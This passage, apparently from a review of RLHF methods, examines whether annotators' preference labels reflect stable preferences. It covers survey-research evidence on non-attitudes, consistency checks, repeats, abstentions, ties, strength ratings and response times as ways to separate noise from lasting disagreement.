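Better estimates cannot settle whether to protect a small group at the expense of the average. Shirali and colleagues favour average utility but call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings the rule may need public participation or institutional approval as well as good predictive performance. It applies the same argument to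 safety limits, which remove some responses before any rule compares them. It asks researchers to report who sets the limits and whether those limits suppress some groups' preferences more than others'.

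## The case that many labels are not stable preferences

Every aggregation rule treats annotators' answers as evidence of what they want. But survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this to RLHF in *Position*. They argue that developers should check whether labels measure preferences before deciding how to combine them, because no method can recover a preference that an annotator never had.

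### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, about 10 in 20 would have. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and chose an answer anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

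Converse's simplest model divides the public into people whose opinions never change and people who answer at random. If s is the share with firm opinions, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.3. The model also implies that people's first answers predict their third answers as well as their second answers do. A question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power fitted this pattern almost perfectly, though other questions fitted less well.

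However, the pattern would also appear if everyone had a fixed attitude and each answer contained an independent error. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the main earlier study with a measurement error model and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, consider Converse's explanation too extreme for most issues and "measurement error" little more than a name for unexplained variation. They propose that most people can think of reasons on both sides of an issue and answer according to whichever reasons come to mind. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

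On this view, an annotator can give unstable answers and still hold real values. For example, someone who compares a cautious response with a direct one may care about both safety and usefulness, but think about safety on one occasion and usefulness on another.

### Preferences constructed while answering

Psychologists who study decisions reached a similar conclusion. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people who choose one gamble over another may still put a higher price on the one they rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that choices also depend on the wording of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example that a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate contain the same information but lead to different choices.

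*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) interprets such reversals as evidence that people often construct preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already have. The reversals violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same order. If annotators choose one response but rate the other higher, it is unclear which order a reward model should learn.

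People's preferences can reverse without their values changing. Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who both chose between apartments and rated them in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*. In their theory, the more important attribute affects choices more than it affects ratings, while the underlying utilities can stay the same.

For example, suppose an annotator values response A at 3 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and response B at 2 and 3. If the annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2 when choosing between responses, A wins by 2.6 to 2.2. If the annotator weights the two qualities equally when rating each response, B wins by 2.5 to 2. A developer could in principle recover the same values from either task, but would need to know how the task affects the weights. Collecting more choices would not reveal the weights the annotator uses in ratings.

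### Different meanings of "helpful"

Annotators can also give stable answers but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A measure has measurement invariance if it works in the same way for different groups. Without it, an average across groups combines answers about different qualities.

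Researchers use differential item functioning analysis to detect differences in how annotators interpret a question. It compares people who are alike on the quality that a set of questions should measure, and checks whether their group still predicts their answer to one of the questions. Interviews about how annotators understood the instructions can also help. Repeating the question would not reveal these differences, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent.

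The developer should rewrite the instructions if annotators misunderstood the criterion, but a personalised model may be appropriate if they want different things. In practice these cases are hard to tell apart. Someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they want support from a chatbot. Asking annotators to judge accuracy, warmth and practicality separately would at least show whether they agree about those qualities and differ only in how they combine them.

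### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four classes of annotation, with checks that help to tell them apart.

| Class | What produced the answer | Main check | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference | Repeat the same item later | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a judgement from whatever seemed important at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
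| Measurement artifact | The annotator was confused or careless, or the question failed to measure what the developer intended | Randomise the order, and test whether items work alike across groups | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Look for consistency across all the checks | Train on the answer, allowing for differences between people |

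To test whether wording affects the labels, a developer might replace "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?". Replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because it adds a second criterion. To test whether order matters, a developer can show the same two responses in both orders and check whether the annotator picks the same one. Picking whichever response comes first suggests that the annotator is saving effort.

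An annotator's consistency score is the share of repeated items on which they give the same answer both times. On a 100-point scale, two ratings count as the same if they are within a threshold, such as 15 points, of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues expect someone with a genuine preference to give consistent answers almost every time. This standard is much stricter than the Bradley-Terry model's. Under that model, someone who chooses one of two responses with probability 0.73 has a real preference, but would contradict themselves on about 39% of repeats.

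### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To measure inconsistency in existing data, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items that had nearly the same meaning and that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

In PRISM, the main analysis found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of pairs. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs.

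Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

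These cases are good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but weaker evidence about why. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. For greetings and similar exchanges, the coding rules came close to implying the result, and all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes. The matching also did not require the preceding conversation to be the same, and a polite reply can be more useful at one point in a conversation than at another. Since all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% classified as non-attitudes does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels.

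### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for differently worded prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged the prompts in three of those pairs equivalent.

| Request | Average rating, wording A | Average rating, wording B | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
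|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Annotators were inconsistent about equally often on the two technical requests, but the effect on the average rating differed. For the app, large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For the reactor, one wording was rated about 15 points higher on average, and hiring more annotators would not remove that difference. A reward model trained on such data could learn to respond to the wording.

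But the two reactor prompts may not have meant the same thing to annotators. One mentions ignoring alarms, which sounds dangerous to anyone, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, with no independent check.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected annotators to rate one prompt as more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, an annotator rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Those ratings are hard to explain as a considered preference, though the annotator may have misread the scale.

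### The inconsistency ratio

To study the effect on aggregation, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for every annotator. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random.

They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the person's ratings then vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

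This interpretation is doubtful for PluriHarms because the ratio measures how much ratings depend on the theme, not whether a person would give the same answer again. Li and colleagues generated prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose a careful annotator rates five prompts in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with how harmful they are. Their ratio is about 1, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about children and 10 to every prompt about finance has a ratio of 0, although they may have read only enough of each prompt to identify its topic.

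Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out. Another possible explanation is that some people rate almost everything in a serious theme as very harmful, which gives them both a high average and little variation within the theme.

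The 13-point gap is the difference in mean rating between the two halves of the sample, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift in the mean after filtering. Removing the half with higher ratios would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report in their abstract that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the half of annotators with lower ratios changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the other half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

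Even a change of 11% could matter for a safety filter. But any split of annotators into a stricter and a more lenient half would change some labels near the threshold. The simulation therefore shows that the labels depend on which annotators the developer keeps, but it doesn't show that their labels are better.

### Why demographic screening would not help

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, gender, education, politics, psychological measures and other traits predicted the inconsistency ratio, and found almost no relationship. The variation between themes was also 4.5 times the variation between annotators. If the ratio measures instability at all, the instability depends more on the theme than on the annotator, so replacing or removing whole annotators is an imprecise way to reduce it.

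Annotators' traits do predict the harm ratings themselves, though only slightly. Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Li and colleagues interpret these patterns as evidence of real differences in perspective.

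This makes bias from filtering hard to detect. Because traits barely predict who has a high ratio, the remaining annotators may have much the same demographic mix as before, but they would be noticeably stricter about harm. A developer would need to compare the ratings as well as the backgrounds of the people removed and the people kept.

### Changes in a rater's state

An annotator's answers may also change during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could lead annotators to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Their labels would then reflect their current state as well as the quality of the responses.

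Under their model, the effect might remain even in a large dataset. If a fraction f of labels come from people in a changed state, and that state raises their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would otherwise split people evenly wins 53% of comparisons, and its fitted reward rises by 0.12 relative to the alternative. With a weak penalty of τ = 0.1, the trained policy's odds of giving that response instead of the alternative would be 3.3 times as high.

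Shared working conditions would also make the uncertainty larger than it appears. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between answers within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation would not change the size of the bias, which comes from a shift in the average.

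Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit method but report no data from raters. The values above are illustrations, and most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation. Testing their most direct prediction, that a preference for validating responses grows with exposure, requires private records of what each rater saw and when.

The proposed public audit would instead measure the emotional style of models' responses to 200 prompts. Its pilot compares three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model trained partly on preference ratings by GPT-4o. The pilot could show whether the measures detect differences in style, but not whether human raters' working conditions caused those differences.

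### Can a noise model handle unstable answers?

Defenders of reward modelling usually argue that it already allows for inconsistent choices. If someone picks response A 75% of the time, a random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this treatment for preferences that people construct from legitimate considerations. They object that the model does not distinguish these preferences from random answers, or from effects of wording and order that the reward model should not learn.

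The objection is weaker than it first appears when the unstable labels are random answers. Suppose 30% of the labels on a pair are coin flips and the other annotators choose A 73% of the time. A then wins 66.1% of comparisons, and the estimated reward difference falls from 0.99 to 0.67. Slips at a rate of 15% would have the same effect, so the existing correction for slips would work if the developer knew the rate. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, coin flips correctly lead to a reward difference of zero.

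A constant slip rate would be wrong, however, if non-attitudes are common on some subjects and rare on others. It also would not correct for a misleading phrase that pushes most annotators in the same direction. In response to proposals for richer noise models, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that each class needs a different remedy, since adding parameters cannot repair an ambiguous question, for example. Their argument is convincing for wording effects, but it does not show that developers should discard every inconsistent answer.

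### Are pairwise choices easier?

Much of the evidence above concerns policy questions or ratings on a 100-point scale, whereas in RLHF people usually choose between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable when the comparison is unfamiliar or value-laden.

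Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found unstable answers in a format closer to preference labeling. In most of their surveys, people chose between two options described by several attributes, such as two political candidates, and later answered the identical question again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins.

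But Jenke and King do not conclude that people lack preferences. They also reject measurement error as the main cause, partly because improved wording made no significant difference in four experiments. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and that nothing else was known about the candidates. When people then voted for four offices, 45% mixed their choices, although A was more likely to be the better choice for every office. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of the respondents mixed their choices.

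One possible explanation is probability matching, in which people choose an option with the same probability that they assign to its being better. If annotators do this, a belief that A has a 75% chance of being better produces a reward difference of log 3, or 1.10, whether they think A would be better by a little or a lot. The fitted reward then measures confidence rather than strength of preference. These experiments also make it harder to conclude from inconsistent answers that a person has no preference, because the respondents were inconsistent even though they knew which candidate was the better bet.

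### Cost and untested benefits

Some of the inconsistency may come from inattention, in which case ordinary quality control would be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and that it varies with wording and content. But attention can also vary with content, so this variation does not rule out inattention.

Checking for inconsistency doesn't have to be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to find people who answer almost at random but too few to rank annotators precisely. An annotator who is consistent on 16 of 20 repeats scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 18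 percentage points. An "unsure" option would also let people avoid inventing an answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting labels with these checks produces a better reward model. Accuracy on ordinary held-out labels would be a poor test, because a model could score well by predicting the effects of wording or order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the same problem for rater state, since held-out labels from the same workforce would contain the same bias. A fair comparison would need test labels that stayed the same when the developer repeated and reworded the questions. The labels would also need to come from a group of annotators that filtering had not made stricter or more lenient overall.

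## Can the data separate noise from lasting disagreement?

When 27 out of 100 annotators vote against the majority, a developer can't tell from the count alone whether they made mistakes, wanted something different or had no preference. The developer can learn more by asking the same people again, letting them abstain or recording how long they take to answer. Each method helps with part of the problem and depends on its own assumptions.

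### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates vary with the task and with the answers annotators can give. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), two annotators independently using a rubric to compare answers to legal questions agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was lower for long research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

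The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict such labels. But a model can do better than a typical expert by always predicting the majority's choice. If 83% of experts favoured the same response in every pair, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but the model would be right 83% of the time. The limit would be 71% only if experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

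Allowing ties can make agreement look much worse. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time, but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one of them had called a tie. However, human agreement approached 80% in *TaP* (2025), which also allowed ties.

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each with labels from two crowd workers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. It also found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

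This could mean that experts and crowd workers value different things, but random error could produce the same figure. Ignoring ties, the figure would be about 9% if all four people independently chose the better response 82% of the time. A fairer test would pair each expert with a crowd worker and check whether these mixed pairs picked opposite winners less often.

These rates all compare different people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times only 68% of the time, although the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences. Some of the other 32% may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the correlation between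 each person's answers.

Participants judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries, so the study has no comparable rate at which people disagreed with each other. Taking that rate from another dataset would be misleading. The experts who compared research reports disagreed with each other 28.6% of the time, less often than the ten participants here failed to repeat their own choices.

### Why annotators disagree

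In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in the text of the prompts and responses. They studied MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, in which three to five people score each response. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The table gives the most common causes. A pair can have several, so the percentages overlap.

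| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence makes this plausible but does not establish it. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the text instead of asking the annotators. They also agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). And even if a difference in length between two responses explains why two annotators disagreed, it doesn't show that either would make the same choice if asked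 again.

Some of the disagreement is unlikely to come from indifference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A reward model trained on the majority preferences in HelpSteer2 scored the responses in such pairs almost as far apart as those in pairs where annotators agreed, with average differences of 1.34 and 1.57 points respectively.

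*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts that have several good answers from pairs in which one response paraphrases the other. People could have lasting preferences between different good answers, but a choice between paraphrases is probably close to random. In a test on 150 pairs, a reward model's predictions correlated with annotators' estimates of public opinion at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The correlation was almost the same whether or not the responses were paraphrases.

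### Three quantities behind a vote

Saravanan and colleagues work out what different kinds of data can reveal about the source of disagreement, without assuming a reward function. In their model, a person who compares responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. Each person has fixed probabilities of these three answers. Let m be a person's probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B, and let a be their probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

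- **μ**, the average of m, is the overall direction of preference.
- **τ**, the variance of m across people, is lasting disagreement. It has nothing to do with the penalty weight τ in policy training.
- **α**, the average of a, is the share of answers with no strict preference.

If the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that people without a strict preference flip a fair coin. The share of people who choose A is then (1 + μ)/2, so a split of 73 to 27 gives μ = 0.46 for any τ and α.

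The vote does put limits on τ and α. Someone's m cannot be larger in size than 1 − a, because the three probabilities sum to one. Since m lies between −1 and 1, it follows that m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over people gives

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every pair of non-negative values within these limits is possible. For the split of 73 to 27, α can be anything from 0 to 0.54. If α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.79.

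Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range, not a single value. More votes of the same kind would not eliminate the range, but the range is much smaller when votes are one-sided. For example, if 95% of people choose A, α is at most 0.1 and τ is at most 0.19.

The uncertainty is greatest for an even split, which fits three completely different situations:

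| Situation | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | People abstain if allowed | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Average out the noise |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | Personalise |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | Ask for more information |

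Anonymous forced choices have the same distribution in all three situations. So any test that uses only these choices to decide between two of the situations has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeat answers identify τ. To see why, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that a person's average answer is m. If the same person answers twice independently, the expected product of the two answers is m², which averages μ² + τ across the population. For two different people, the expected product is μ². Two answers disagree when their product is −1, so the probability of disagreement is half of one minus the expected product:

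D(different people) = (1 − μ²)/2

D(same person) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting one from the other gives τ = 2[D(different people) − D(same person)].

For example, if two people disagree 40% of the time and a person asked twice changes their answer 15% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. The 40% also implies that μ² is 0.2, so about 72% of choices favour the more popular response, which we call A.

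The share of people who favour B is uncertain even when τ is known exactly, so this τ does not imply that half the population dissents. The same figures would arise if 77% of people leaned towards A and 23% towards B, and everyone chose the response they leaned towards 92% of the time. They would also arise if 57% always chose A, 13% always chose B and 30% flipped a coin.

τ can be positive even if nobody favours B. Suppose half the annotators choose A 95% of the time and the other half, who are less careful, choose it 60% of the time. Then τ is 0.12, although everyone favours A. But differences in reliability can explain only a limited amount of τ. If nobody favours B, m lies between 0 and 1, so m² is at most m and τ is at most μ − μ². In the example with disagreement rates of 40% and 15%, this limit is 0.25 but τ is 0.5, so some people must choose B more often than A.

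### Letting people abstain

If annotators can abstain, α is the share who do, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. Suppose 63% choose A, 17% choose B and 20% abstain. If the interface had forced a choice, the abstainers would have split evenly, and the result would have been 73% for A and 27% for B.

Abstentions alone don't identify τ, since the 17% who chose B might choose A tomorrow. Repeats alone leave α uncertain, because an undecided person who flips a coin looks the same as someone whose preference keeps changing. In the example with τ = 0.5, α could be anything from 0 to 0.3. A developer needs both abstentions and repeats to find all three quantities.

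Three-way choices can identify the distribution of people's weights on features, but only by assuming that the reward is linear. Repeats and abstention work for a single pair without any such assumption.

### How many labels are needed

Saravanan and colleagues also consider a developer who sets thresholds for α and τ. The developer asks for more information about a pair if α is above its threshold. If only τ is above its threshold, the developer personalises, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable probability of getting any pair wrong. The following numbers of labels per pair are enough:

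- (32/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) people who answer twice
- (128/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) single anonymous choices
- (2/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) answers with an option to abstain

For one pair with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 15,320 people answering twice, 61,280 single choices and 958 answers with the abstain option. These bounds are very cautious. Ordinary standard errors suggest that 200 people answering twice and 1,000 single choices would be enough to estimate τ to within about 0.11 when the disagreement rates are 40% and 15%. That is still far more data than developers collect for one pair.

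The equation for τ also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could take 1,000 pairs at random, and for each pair ask one person to judge it twice and two other people to judge it once each. With the same disagreement rates, this would estimate the average τ to within about 0.08. The developer would learn how much of the dataset's disagreement lasts, but not which pairs it lasts on.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They created three kinds of pair that called for different actions but had the same distribution of votes. With 512 anonymous choices per pair, a rule that used only those choices did little better than chance. Lasting disagreement became recognisable when repeats were added, and missing preferences when abstentions were added. Only the combination reliably recovered all three actions. The experiment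 confirms the mathematics but does not estimate τ or α for real annotators.

### When repeats and abstentions mislead

The formula for τ assumes that people do not remember their first answer. Suppose everyone's preference changes at random, so that two independent answers would disagree 50% of the time. If people remember and repeat their first answer half the time, they will contradict themselves only 25% of the time, and τ will appear to be 0.5 when it is really 0. A longer gap between the two answers reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds, which makes τ look too small.

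Habits also count as lasting disagreement. If the responses always appear in the same order, and half the annotators always click the left one and the other half always click the right one, τ is 1. Randomising the order each time removes this effect, but Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ also includes lasting differences in how people interpret the question.

Developers can avoid the memory problem by looking for patterns across different items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into parts due to item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and the tendency of particular annotators to agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, stable differences and consistent patterns of agreement explained disagreement better than random error around one right answer did. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove careless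 labels while keeping systematic disagreement. In synthetic data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods did. It would be less useful where backgrounds do little to predict people's answers, as in PRISM.

Abstaining is ambiguous too. A person may abstain because the responses are equally good, because both are bad, because they cannot judge or because they want to finish quickly. People with non-attitudes may not abstain. The model's α combines all these reasons for abstaining, and separating them requires more answer options.

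The fair coin is also a favourable assumption. Suppose 40% of people have no strict preference but pick the longer response three quarters of the time when they have to choose. The longer response's share of choices is then 10 percentage points higher than it would be with a fair coin, and a reward model will treat that gain as a real preference for length.

### Ties

Two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model make use of ties. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people declare a tie when they perceive a difference smaller than some threshold h. If d is the difference in reward between A and B, A wins with probability σ(d − h), B wins with probability σ(−d − h), and the rest are ties. In Davidson's 1970 model, the probabilities of A, B and a tie are in the ratio

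e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : 2ν,

where a larger ν means more ties.

Suppose equally good responses tie half the time, so h = log 3 and ν = 1. When d = 1, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A wins 47.5% of the time and B 10.9%, while Davidson's model predicts 38.7% and 14.3%. Developers often discard ties and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining choices. This gives the correct difference of 1 if Davidson's model is true, but 1.47 if the Rao-Kupper model is true.

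Ties can also help distinguish divided annotators from indifferent ones. In the Rao-Kupper model with threshold h = log 3, indifferent people tie 50% of the time. If half the population has d = 3 and half has d = −3, only 11% of answers are ties. But indifferent people with a threshold of 0.23 would also tie 11% of the time, so the developer needs to know the threshold, which may vary between people. On the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

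In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on very objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that a tie is not good evidence that two models are equally capable. A tie may still be good evidence that two responses are equally good, since a weak model and a strong one can both answer an easy question correctly.

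In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both tie models into DPO. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. With either tie model, performance stayed about the same as without the tied pairs, and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy. In the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. However, pairs in the 2024 experiments counted as tied when an automatic measure or a trained model gave both responses similar scores. The results are therefore evidence about how to train on near-equal responses but not about what people mean when they declare a tie.

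### Strength ratings

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response could help separate a close call from a serious disagreement. If annotators split evenly and all call their choice "slightly better", they may be nearly indifferent. If they all call it "much better", they are more likely to have different preferences, though people can also be confidently wrong.

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives weak support for using these ratings. People preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

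*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train on strength ratings without assuming that everyone uses the scale in the same way. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the stronger ones. It uses only the order of the ratings and never compares one annotator's ratings with another's. With MultiPref as the training data, its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test was 0.6 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

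Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. Padmakumar and colleagues used a similar method, but with ten votes per pair simulated by Llama 3 70B. Their loss encourages a larger reward difference when the votes are unanimous than when they are split. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation with annotators' estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

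Both methods treat a split vote as a weak preference, whatever caused it. A pair that divides people into two committed camps and a pair that nobody cares about would both get a small reward difference. The methods can therefore improve predictions without separating noise from lasting disagreement.

### Response times

Response times could in principle distinguish these two cases, even when each person answers anonymously and only once. In the drift-diffusion model, a person's accumulated evidence moves randomly with an average drift v, equal to the difference in utility between A and B. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches b and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v, or b² when v = 0.

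Suppose b = 1 and the vote is evenly split. If everyone is indifferent, the average response time is 1. If half the population has v = 2 and half has v = −2, the average is 0.48.

Alós-Ferrer and co-workers had earlier used response times to infer which option people prefer when their choices are noisy. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the average utility difference across a population. They prove that, for any known b, exactly one smooth way of weighting choices by response time gives an unbiased estimate of this average. They also show how to estimate b from the response times, mainly those of the fastest answers. Their estimate of the average converges to the true value as the number of people grows.

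In the student grant example, this would correct the majority's error. With b = 0.5, students who gain 10 units from hearing about the grant decide almost five times as fast as those who lose 1 unit.

The result requires everyone to have the same b. A cautious person has a higher b and takes longer to decide, so the method could underestimate how strong their preference is.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, its estimated weights on money and delay were within about 4° of the average of separate Bradley-Terry fits for each person. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit was off by 6° or 7°. The improvement was consistent but small, and these choices involved only two numbers instead of long passages of text.

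The evidence from language model data is less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues' method uses response times, and in simulations it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. But it did poorly on the real response times in MultiPref. They suggest this is because MultiPref's annotators also spent time rating the strength of their preferences, judging separate qualities and writing justifications. A dataset that recorded only the time taken to choose would be a better test.

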